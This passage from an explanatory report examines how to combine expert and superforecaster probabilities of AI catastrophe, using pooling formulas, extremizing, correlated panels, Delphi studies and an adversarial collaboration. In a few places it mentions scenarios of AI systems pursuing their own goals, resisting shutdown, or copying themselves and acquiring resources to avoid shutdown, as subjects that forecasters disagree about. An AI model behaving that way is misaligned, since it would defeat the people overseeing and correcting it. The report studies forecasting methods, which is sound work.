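| Lowest group says one in a million | 7.7% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Lowest group says zero | 7.7% | 0% | 3% |

The linear pool gives almost the same result whether a group forecasts 0.4% or one in a million. That wastes information if the group has a good reason for the lower forecast. But few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, and the answer format alone can change their forecasts enormously. If a different format made the lowest group's forecast a thousand times smaller, the geometric mean would fall from 3.0% to 0.3%.

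A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are. At least one in 20 of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues answered 0%, so the formula would be useless on their individual answers. An analyst can replace zeros with a small minimum, but the result then depends on the minimum chosen. If the lowest group's forecast is zero, a minimum of 0.1% gives a pooled forecast of 1.9%, and a minimum of 0.01% gives 0.9%. Taking the median within each group first avoids most of this problem, because a few zeros barely move a group's median.

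### Rival theories or noisy judgement?

Tammet and colleagues work out when each formula gives exactly the right probability. The linear pool is right when each forecast applies to a different possible case and nobody knows which case is real. In their example, the answer to a question about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being yes if the question means the English city and an 80% chance if it means the one in Massachusetts. If the two meanings are equally likely, the probability of yes is 55%.

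Some disagreement about AI has this form. One group may believe that advanced systems will pursue their own goals, while another believes they will remain controllable tools. If one of these theories is right and each group's forecast is correct under its own theory, the linear pool gives the overall risk. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues similarly for the linear pool when someone hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

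Log-odds measure the strength of evidence, so *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets the geometric mean as the forecast of a hypothetical expert whose evidence was as strong as the average expert's. Tammet and colleagues show that the formula is exact for two forecasters who have the same evidence. That case can't explain a fiftyfold gap, since people who start from the same probability and interpret the same evidence correctly should agree. A better reason to use the formula for AI risk is that people judge small probabilities badly. If each group's log-odds equal the correct value plus a random error of similar size, averaging them is the natural way to reduce the error.

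Both explanations probably account for part of the gap. Some of it seems to come from how people judge extreme risks in general, as the XPT suggested, and that favours the geometric mean. But the groups also disagree about how AI works and how society would respond, which favours the linear pool. An organiser who can't tell how much each explanation contributes should publish both results, 3.0% and 7.8% in the example.

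### Adding up causes, learning from evidence and pooling dates

The linear pool has a practical advantage for surveys that ask about several causes of disaster, because its results for the separate causes add up to its result for the total. Suppose one group puts the risk from deliberate misuse at 19% and from accidents at 1%, a second group says the reverse, and the two causes can't both occur. Both groups then put the total at 20%. The linear pool gives 10% for each cause, which adds up to 20%. The geometric mean of odds gives 4.6% for each cause, or 9.3% together, but 20% if the organiser asks only about the total.

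The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently than the linear pool. Suppose a safety test produces a result that every group considers four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. In the three-group example, the geometric mean rises from 3.0% to 11.2%, whether the groups update before or after the analyst pools their forecasts. The linear pool gives 20.9% if the groups update first and 25.3% if the analyst pools first. This is less of an objection to the linear pool than it seems, because the discrepancy disappears if the analyst also gives more weight to the groups that had thought the result more likely, as someone unsure which theory is right should do.

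When experts forecast dates or quantities, averaging their percentiles can produce a range that none of them believes. If one expert's 90% range for an event is 2028 to 2032 and another's is 2048 to 2060, averaging the ends gives 2038 to 2046, a period to which each expert gave a chance of 5% at most. A linear pool of the full distributions would keep both possibilities. Colson and Cooke report that pools made by averaging percentiles had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of 33 panels, while the best single expert scored that low in only seven.

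### Why extremizing helps in tournaments

Extremizing means moving a pooled forecast away from 50%, towards whichever of 0 or 100% is nearer. A common method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor *γ* greater than 1:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *γ* × (average log-odds).

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why moving a combined forecast closer to 0 or 100% can help. First, probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100%, so random errors near either end tend to pull the average towards 50%. This affects the mean of the probabilities but not the median or, arguably, the mean of the log-odds. Second, each forecaster knows only part of the available evidence and so stays cautious, which affects all three averages.

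For example, suppose five people start at 50%, each sees an independent piece of evidence, and each arrives at 60%, or odds of 1.5. Someone with all the evidence would multiply the five odds to get 7.6, a probability of 88%. Every ordinary average gives 60%, which would be correct only if all five had seen the same evidence. The right *γ* is 5 when the evidence is independent and 1 when it is the same.

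In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested a formula of this type on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people and found it more accurate than the common alternatives. The Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts also included an extremizing step. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. When forecasters differ in how much they know, pushing the pooled forecast slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to harm it.

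The right size of the push depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. A small example illustrates the model in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017). Two analysts estimate the chance that the next loan will default, and both start by treating every default rate as equally likely. After seeing *d* defaults among *n* loans, each should forecast (*d* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One has seen two loans, both of which defaulted, and forecasts 75%, while the other has seen one default and one repayment and forecasts 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

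If they saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, and the right forecast is 67%. If they had one loan in common, there were three loans and two defaults, and the right forecast is 60%. The analyst should therefore make the average more extreme in the first case and less extreme in the second, even though the individual forecasts are the same in both cases. Members of an AI panel are probably closer to the second case, since they read many of the same papers and follow the same benchmarks.

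### Why extremizing is hazardous for rare events

The usual formula treats any forecast below 50% as evidence against the event, but for a rare event, a forecast of 3% may reflect strong evidence in its favour. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so an analyst extremizing the forecast should raise it, whereas the usual formula would lower it.

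The correct starting point is the probability that everyone would have given before seeing their own evidence. If its log-odds are *b*, the formula becomes

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b* + *γ* × (average log-odds − *b*).

The table applies this to the three-group example, where the geometric mean before extremizing is 3.0%.

| Starting probability | Result with *γ* = 1.5 | Result with *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
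| 50%, as in the usual formula | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 8.9% |

With *γ* = 2, the result can be 0.1% or 8.9% even though no group has changed its forecast. For rain or loan defaults, an analyst can find the starting probability in past records. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a method that includes the starting probability by combining several algorithms' predictions for about a million US home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and 73,000 used cars, of which about 12% were defective. The method was more accurate than existing ones. There are no such records for AI catastrophe, and people who disagree about the risk would probably disagree about the starting probability too.

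A mistake would also be hard to detect. Tournament organisers can adjust *γ* after seeing a few dozen results, but a panel on extinction will never have any. An organiser should therefore leave forecasts of AI catastrophe unextremized, even if extremizing improves the same panel's forecasts of benchmarks or revenue.

### How fifty colleagues can count as two

Errors that people share survive averaging, so a large panel can be worth much less than its size suggests. If *n* forecasters have errors with variance *σ*² and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, their average has an error variance of

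*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*.

An average of *m* independent forecasters would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters, by the same formula as for correlated benchmark results:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the upper limits for this problem tend to be very low. The table shows some values.

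| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 50 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

High correlations seem to be common. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites a finding that 93% of the expert studies tested had correlations of 0.67 or more. At that level, a panel of any size provides at most as much information as one and a half independent experts. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, but notes that agreement between experts varies a lot by field.

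The problem is most extreme with AI forecasters, because an organiser can run thousands of copies of one model at little cost. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies the earlier research on dependent experts to groups of AI agents, which can produce more reports without adding any evidence.

An organiser can't tell how correlated a group's errors are from how much its members disagree, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged. The wide range of answers from AI researchers therefore doesn't prove that their average is close to the truth.

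The effective number also helps determine how much to extremize. In Lichtendahl and colleagues' model, equally good forecasters get weights that add up to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between what they know. This total has the same role as *γ*, on a scale similar to log-odds. Fifty forecasters with independent evidence would justify a factor of 50, but fifty with a correlation of 0.5 would justify only about 2.

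### Weighting groups before individuals

Suppose a panel has 50 lab staff and 10 academics, all equally accurate. Each person's error has a variance of 1, errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5, and errors in different groups are unrelated. The lab staff's average forecast then has an error variance of 0.51, and the academics' average has an error variance of 0.55. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that a weighted average of the group averages is best in such a case. If the weights are inversely proportional to the variances, the lab staff get 52% of the weight, although they make up 83% of the panel.

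| How the analyst weights the panel | Weight for lab staff | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Every person equally | 83% | 0.369 |
| Both groups equally | 50% | 0.265 |
| Best weights | 52% | 0.265 |

Counting every person equally makes the error variance 39% larger than counting the groups equally. The conclusion still holds if errors in different groups are somewhat correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the best weight for the lab staff is only 54%.

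In a large panel, the less accurate group can deserve more weight. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in a small group, but that the type whose errors are least correlated with each other should dominate a large one. Suppose each insider has an error variance of 1 and each outsider 1.5, and that errors have a correlation of 0.8 among insiders, 0.3 among outsiders and zero between the two groups. In a panel of one insider and one outsider, the insider should get 60% of the weight. With 50 of each, the insiders together should get only 37%, because averaging removes most of the outsiders' error but little of the insiders'.

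The main objection to group weights is that group boundaries are arbitrary, and splitting a group in two gives its forecast more influence. Splitting the 20% group in the first example raises the linear pool from 7.8% to 10.9% and the geometric mean from 3.0% to 5.0%. People also belong to more than one group. An engineer at an AI company may have ties to effective altruism and share errors with both groups.

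Weights based on correlations don't have this weakness. If the organiser splits the 50 lab staff into two groups of 25 but the correlation between all their errors is still 0.5, the best weight for the two groups together remains 52%. However, the correlations are hard to measure. An organiser could estimate them from questions that have resolved, but people who make the same mistakes about benchmarks may make different ones about catastrophe. In practice, the organiser will have to judge where to draw the boundaries between groups, and shared employers, training and sources of information are better grounds for this than job titles.

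## Does structured discussion reduce the need for weights?

Structured discussion can correct misunderstandings and spread evidence that only some panelists had, but it has not brought forecasts of AI catastrophe close enough together to make weights unimportant. In one intensive attempt, two groups with opposing views worked together for eight weeks and finished with median forecasts of 20% and 0.12%.

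### How Delphi works

In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions several times, without knowing who gave which answer, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, originally developed it for military purposes. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment.

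*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a version with four questionnaires. After a round, the organiser finds the range containing the middle half of the answers. People outside that range can change or defend their answers, and then everyone answers again. The final result is a statistic such as the median, so nobody has to sign a joint statement.

Helmer-Hirschberg, one of the inventors of the Delphi method, listed giving some opinions more weight than others as a possible refinement. He therefore saw weights as an addition to discussion, not something it replaces. In practice, organisers usually weight answers equally, according to *BARD* (2020), which adapts Delphi to help groups build probability models.

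The evidence on accuracy is favourable but limited. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, cites Rowe and Wright's finding that Delphi groups forecast more accurately than unstructured ones. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) cites an earlier review by Rowe and Wright and notes that accuracy may depend heavily on how much detail panelists exchange between rounds, and on their knowledge and forecasting skill. The 2023 paper also found only one study of Delphi's long-term accuracy. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Later reviews partly answer that criticism, but not for forecasts decades ahead.

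### Convergence and accuracy

Delphi reliably produces agreement. In RAND's experiments, a wide spread of first answers usually narrowed with each round (Dalkey, 1968, *Experiments in Group Prediction*). But the spread narrows whether people move towards the majority or towards those who know more.

In an invented example, ten people forecast a benchmark score that turns out to be 60%. Eight say 30%, and the other two, who know about a new training method, say 60%. The table compares four possible outcomes. Its last column gives the weight that the two informed people's original forecast would need in a weighted average to produce the same mean.

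| What happens in the discussion | Gap between the camps | Mean forecast | Error | Implied weight of the informed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 30 points | 36% | 24 points | 20% |
| The pair moves halfway to the majority | 15 points | 33% | 27 points | 10% |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 15 points | 36% | 24 points | 20% |
| The majority moves halfway to the pair | 15 points | 48% | 12 points | 60% |

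The gap halves in each of the last three cases, but the forecast gets worse in one, stays the same in another and improves greatly in the third. Discussion here keeps the weights but lets the panelists set them by deciding whom to believe. This works well if they respond to good reasons and badly if they respond to numbers or rank.

An organiser can test whether discussion made the forecasts more accurate by scoring the first and last rounds separately on questions that resolve. The first-round average is the right benchmark because it takes no extra work to collect. Discussion also leaves panelists with more evidence in common, which weakens the case for extremizing their combined forecast.

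### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a modified form of Delphi. Each person first researches the question and makes a private estimate with reasons. The group then sees the estimates and discusses them, usually with a facilitator who clears up ambiguous wording and asks for counterarguments. Afterwards everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically.

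The main difference from classic Delphi is that participants talk to one another directly instead of only reading summaries. They submit their final estimates privately, which protects anyone who still disagrees. The organiser can still weight those estimates equally, by performance or by group.

The reasons experts give can also help set the weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* combines a version of Delphi with a statistical model that can group experts by their written rationales. For an AI panel, this could work better than grouping them by employer. An academic and an engineer who both expect advanced systems to resist shutdown may share more errors than two engineers who disagree about it.

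### A Delphi study of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the largest recent use of Delphi on AI risk, which ran from September to November 2025. The study recruited experts through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, professional networks and a public form for self-nominations. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited directly or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. In all, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 finished all three rounds.

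Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030. Between rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, other people's anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. Later rounds opened with each person's earlier answers filled in, which saved time but may have discouraged people from changing them.

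The table gives the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome for five of the 24 risks, both if governments and companies carry on as they are and if they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Current practices continue | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
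| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive pressure among developers and states | 16.6% | 7% |

All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more even with precautions. These figures are much higher than most forecasts of AI catastrophe, largely because a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an equivalent harm to society was enough to qualify. The risks also overlap, so the figures can't simply be added together. People chose which risks to rate, so those most worried about a risk may have been the most likely to assess it.

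The organisers report that after three Delphi rounds, experts still diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They conclude that Delphi exposes such disagreements without resolving them. The published means are in effect an equally weighted linear pool, so the highest forecasts dominate them.

The study can't show whether insiders and outsiders differ. Only nine of the 227 people who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company, and each rated only some of the risks. Its results by sector rank industries by exposure to harm, with information, finance and national security at the top. Equal weights gave staff at frontier AI companies about 4% of the total influence, but nobody deliberately chose that share.

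### Breaking a risk into smaller questions

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, applies IDEA to the steps that lead to a disaster instead of to one overall probability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the risk of cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. Experts first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how the figures would change if an AI model reached a given score on a benchmark. Each estimate includes a most likely value and a range, and a computer simulation combines the estimates.

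Suppose that 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, that 10% succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. The expected loss is $40 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 15%, the loss rises to $60 million. Two panelists whose totals differ tenfold may find, by comparing their estimates for each of these inputs, that they disagree only about the number of attackers. They can then focus their discussion on that.

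This also changes the question of weights, because different people can be the best judges of different steps, and one set of weights for the whole risk would ignore that. Lab staff may know most about what a model can do, while security specialists know more about attackers and insurers know more about losses. A generalist forecaster can question all of them about base rates and overconfidence.

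Murray and colleagues have tested the approach most thoroughly on cyberattacks, and they do not claim that it suits diffuse harms such as labour market disruption. They also point out that few people know both AI and a particular risk well, so they are exploring language models as additional estimators.

### Months of paid persuasion

The XPT tested whether four months of discussion, with financial incentives to share their best arguments, would bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was true even of the most active participants.

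In comments under the institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. This participant's team had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous usernames, and the participant thought teams of three to five might have felt more engaging. Another doubted that such complex subjects could be discussed well in written threads and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

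### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The institute's next project addressed many of these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers with knowledge of AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

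Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. Moderators joined most of the calls and ran an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years.

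| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% on the log-odds scale. Some of the narrowing came from outside events. GPT-4 had just appeared, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of policymakers or the public.

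If each group's median is treated as its forecast, an equally weighted linear pool would have fallen from 12.6% to 10.1% during the eight-week project. At the end, giving the concerned group a quarter of the weight would produce 5.1%, and giving it three-quarters would produce 15.0%. The difference between those two results is about four times the change in the equally weighted pool during the project.

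### Why the two sides still disagreed

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, participants described their opponents' case much as the opponents did. Some still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without seeing why someone finds it convincing.

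Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap either. Participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Small changes from the sceptics are mathematically likely, because a person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%.

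The sides differed more about the long run. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned participants and 30% for the sceptics. Some of this agreement comes from the wider definition of harm, which could include a halving of the population or very low wellbeing.

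Rosenberg and colleagues also found a deeper disagreement about what counts as evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that other species often went extinct after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what to conclude. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory to explain it, so the concerned group's reliance on theory may not reflect a general preference for it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against the concerned group's argument. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, which weakens that reply.

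Participants in adversarial collaborations on other subjects often change their beliefs only a little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars questioned said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many had learned when each side's theory held. The AI collaboration likewise clarified the disagreement, which can help an organiser choose between a linear pool and a geometric mean.

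### Confidentiality and status in a mixed panel

Discussion depends on people sharing their reasons, which company staff often can't do. In a Delphi round, an employee whose unusual forecast is based on a secret test result would have to defend the forecast without mentioning the test. Other panelists might ignore the forecast, or give it too much weight because they suspect a secret. In the XPT, a biology expert similarly failed to convince superforecasters of the danger from engineered pathogens, and partly blamed the tournament's rules against sharing hazardous information.

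Employees can still point out which public evidence is misleading, explain how a type of safety test works and correct false assumptions about how companies operate. They can also answer other people's questions without making forecasts. The adversarial collaboration held sessions of this kind, in which most of the sceptics questioned experts from DeepMind, a UK government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Employees' forecasts can reflect secrets too, although on a narrow question, such as the date of a product launch, the forecast could reveal the secret.

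Status is a separate problem, because a senior scientist from a famous lab may persuade people through rank, and an academic who hopes to work there may hesitate to object. *BARD* recommends hiding identities because seniority can reflect personality or background instead of skill. The evidence that reputation poorly predicts accuracy supports this. But anonymity has a drawback, as the complaint about usernames in the XPT shows, and it may fail in a small group. The only company employee on a panel of ten would be easy to recognise, even though nine can remain hidden among 272 people.

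Hiding names also can't stop people from trusting their own side. For both groups in the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think such a change would influence people mainly as a sign of new evidence, rather than through pressure to conform. Either way, a safety researcher may learn more from a colleague's doubts than from the forecasts of ten superforecasters.

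Keeping the private first estimates partly protects an organiser against both problems. If an employee starts at 16% and moves to 11% after hearing a good counterargument, the later figure is probably better. If the employee moves only because everyone else said 10% and the reasons for 16% were confidential, the discussion has removed the information that justified inviting an insider.

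## Can accuracy on short-term questions tell us whose risk forecasts to trust?

Accuracy on short-term questions has so far given almost no guidance about whose forecasts of AI catastrophe to trust. In the one large test, people who made accurate forecasts over three years held much the same views on long-term risk as people who made inaccurate ones. A longer record might not show whom to trust either, because rare events provide very little feedback. Researchers have developed substitutes, such as scoring people on how well they predict one another's forecasts, but these don't establish whose judgement to treat as correct. AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best humans, but their forecasts of catastrophe are as hard to check as human ones.

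### What performance weights assume

An organiser who gives accurate forecasters more weight on AI risk assumes that some people are reliably better than others at forecasting questions that resolve, and that the same people are also better at forecasting questions that don't. Past panels and tournaments support the first assumption, but the second is very hard to test. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies" for long-run outcomes.

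Some good habits probably carry over from short-term questions to risk forecasts, such as checking how often similar events have happened and avoiding overconfidence, but others may not. Always assuming that the world changes slowly works well on most one-year questions, but it would be a liability if AI caused a sharp break with the past. Forecasting skill has already failed to carry over between much more similar kinds of questions. Todd found that the forecasters with the best records on geopolitics underestimated AI progress the most.

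### The XPT's test

The XPT's organisers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their forecasts of several catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. It concludes that short-term accuracy provides limited evidence so far about whose long-term forecasts are most credible.

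Even if skill on short-term questions carries over to forecasting risk, favouring the accurate forecasters barely changes the combined estimate when accurate and inaccurate forecasters give similar estimates. An organiser who fully trusted short-term accuracy still couldn't use it to choose between the experts' estimate of a 3% chance of extinction from AI and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

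However, 38 questions measure skill poorly, so skill may still be related to views on risk. Even if all 169 participants had answered every question, only a correlation of about 0.15 or more would have been statistically significant. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, but skill explains only a quarter of the variation in scores and luck explains the rest. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and the study would fail to detect it about half the time.

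Two opposite tendencies could also have cancelled out. Many of the 38 questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, so people who give low probabilities to everything scored better. On the AI questions, people who expected fast progress scored better, and they may also worry more about AI. A clear correlation would therefore have been hard to interpret too. If the most accurate participants had given the lowest estimates of extinction, they might have understood the risk better, or they might just have been lucky that the three years were quiet.

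When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers will be able to compare forecasters' long-term views with their accuracy over about eight years. A few of these questions are more closely related to catastrophe than questions about benchmark scores are. One is about how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will have been declared by 2030, and both groups expected about two. Another is about nuclear weapons causing significant casualties. If no such attack happens, that will be little evidence of whether 3% or 0.4% was the better forecast.

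### How little rare events reveal

Suppose two people forecast 100 independent events. One gives each event a 3% chance, and the other gives each 0.4%. The table shows how likely it is, under each forecast, that a given number of events will happen, and how strongly that result would favour one forecaster over the other.

| Events that happen | Probability if 3% is right | Probability if 0.4% is right | Forecast favoured |
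|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 67% | 0.4%, by 14 to 1 |
| 1 | 14.7% | 26.9% | 0.4%, by 1.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 5.3% | 3%, by 4.2 to 1 |
| 3 | 22.7% | 0.7% | 3%, by 32 to 1 |

One more or one fewer event happening changes the odds on who is right almost eightfold. If the person who says 3% is right, there is still a 19% chance that at most one of the 100 independent events happens, in which case the evidence favours the wrong person. Any series of real disasters would probably be shorter, and its events more closely connected.

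Extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be scored over a series of outcomes. Humanity's survival to 2100 would favour a forecast of a 0.4% extinction risk over one of 3% by only 1.03 to 1. If both forecasters spread their risk evenly over the years, ten years of survival would favour the lower forecast by about 1.004 to 1.

The optimists and pessimists on LEAP's panel disagreed mainly about whether an AI disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Organisers could instead score forecasts of smaller disasters, which should be more common, but a person could predict the number of those perfectly and still be wrong about whether one would grow that large.

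### Scoring people on how well they predict one another

Intersubjective scoring rates people on how well they predict what others will say, so it can be done before the outcome is known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organisers put strong forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and reach the best available answer should do the same, because that answer is also the best prediction of the group's median.

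They tested the idea on ten questions about the following few weeks, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and offered each group five $100 prizes. In the first group, the prizes went to the people whose answers were closest to the actual outcomes. In the second, they went to those whose answers were closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and in the third, they went to people drawn at random. The table gives the typical error in each group, adjusted so that lower numbers are better.

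| Basis for the prize | Error in middle estimates | Error across all percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters themselves, scored on outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For middle estimates, rewarding people for predicting superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcome. Across all percentiles it worked slightly worse, but still better than offering no reward for accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it would work for questions about extinction. Superforecasters are usually close to the truth about next month's oil price, so the two targets were nearly the same, but nobody knows how far any panel's median on AI risk is from the truth.

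Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail. In their example, three people must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could all answer zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. The problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard, and if they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number. The second condition fails for AI risk, where careful people have reached estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

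The method can also reward conformity. To score well, someone who believes the risk is 10% but expects the other group to say 1% should answer 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that participants have less reason to adjust for others' bias when the others have strong records. But superforecasters have a poor record on AI progress, and a safety researcher who predicted their median accurately would show only that they understand superforecasters. The organiser must also decide whose median counts as correct, which again requires deciding how to weight the groups.

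Insiders would have a particular problem, because the method discourages people from using information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, since a piece of information is less likely to escape everyone in a larger group. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams don't solve the problem for company secrets. If each outsider has a 0.1% chance of learning a secret test result, there is a 95% chance that all 50 miss it, so an employee who knows the result would do best to ignore it.

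### LEAP's question about its own panel

Using a panel's opinion as the outcome has caused a different problem for LEAP. Its organisers wanted to know whether AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. People may still disagree about that in 2030, so the organisers asked experts to forecast the panel's own votes, which can be counted. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, and the organisers at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. They corrected the wording after critics objected.

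A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a probability of *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose it if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The expert's predicted share is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If *a* is 80% and *b* is 15%, an expert who answers 23% thinks rapid progress has a 12% chance. If *a* is 60% and *b* is 2%, the same answer implies a 36% chance. Some panelists probably also misread the question and gave a probability, so the results mix different quantities. Another objection in the same critique is that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, so people who expect much less have no suitable option.

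The error also affects the earlier estimate that LEAP's forecasts imply a 4% to 8% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, because that calculation treated the predicted shares as probabilities. LEAP's experts also answered a more direct question, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their forecast as 5%, within that range. The organisers could have avoided the confusion by asking people directly what they believe, alongside a question they could score.

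### Near-term questions that would change a long-run forecast

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that would be evidence about the long-run risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which earlier events would substantially change their forecasts of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how they would revise their forecast of extinction if it happened or didn't.

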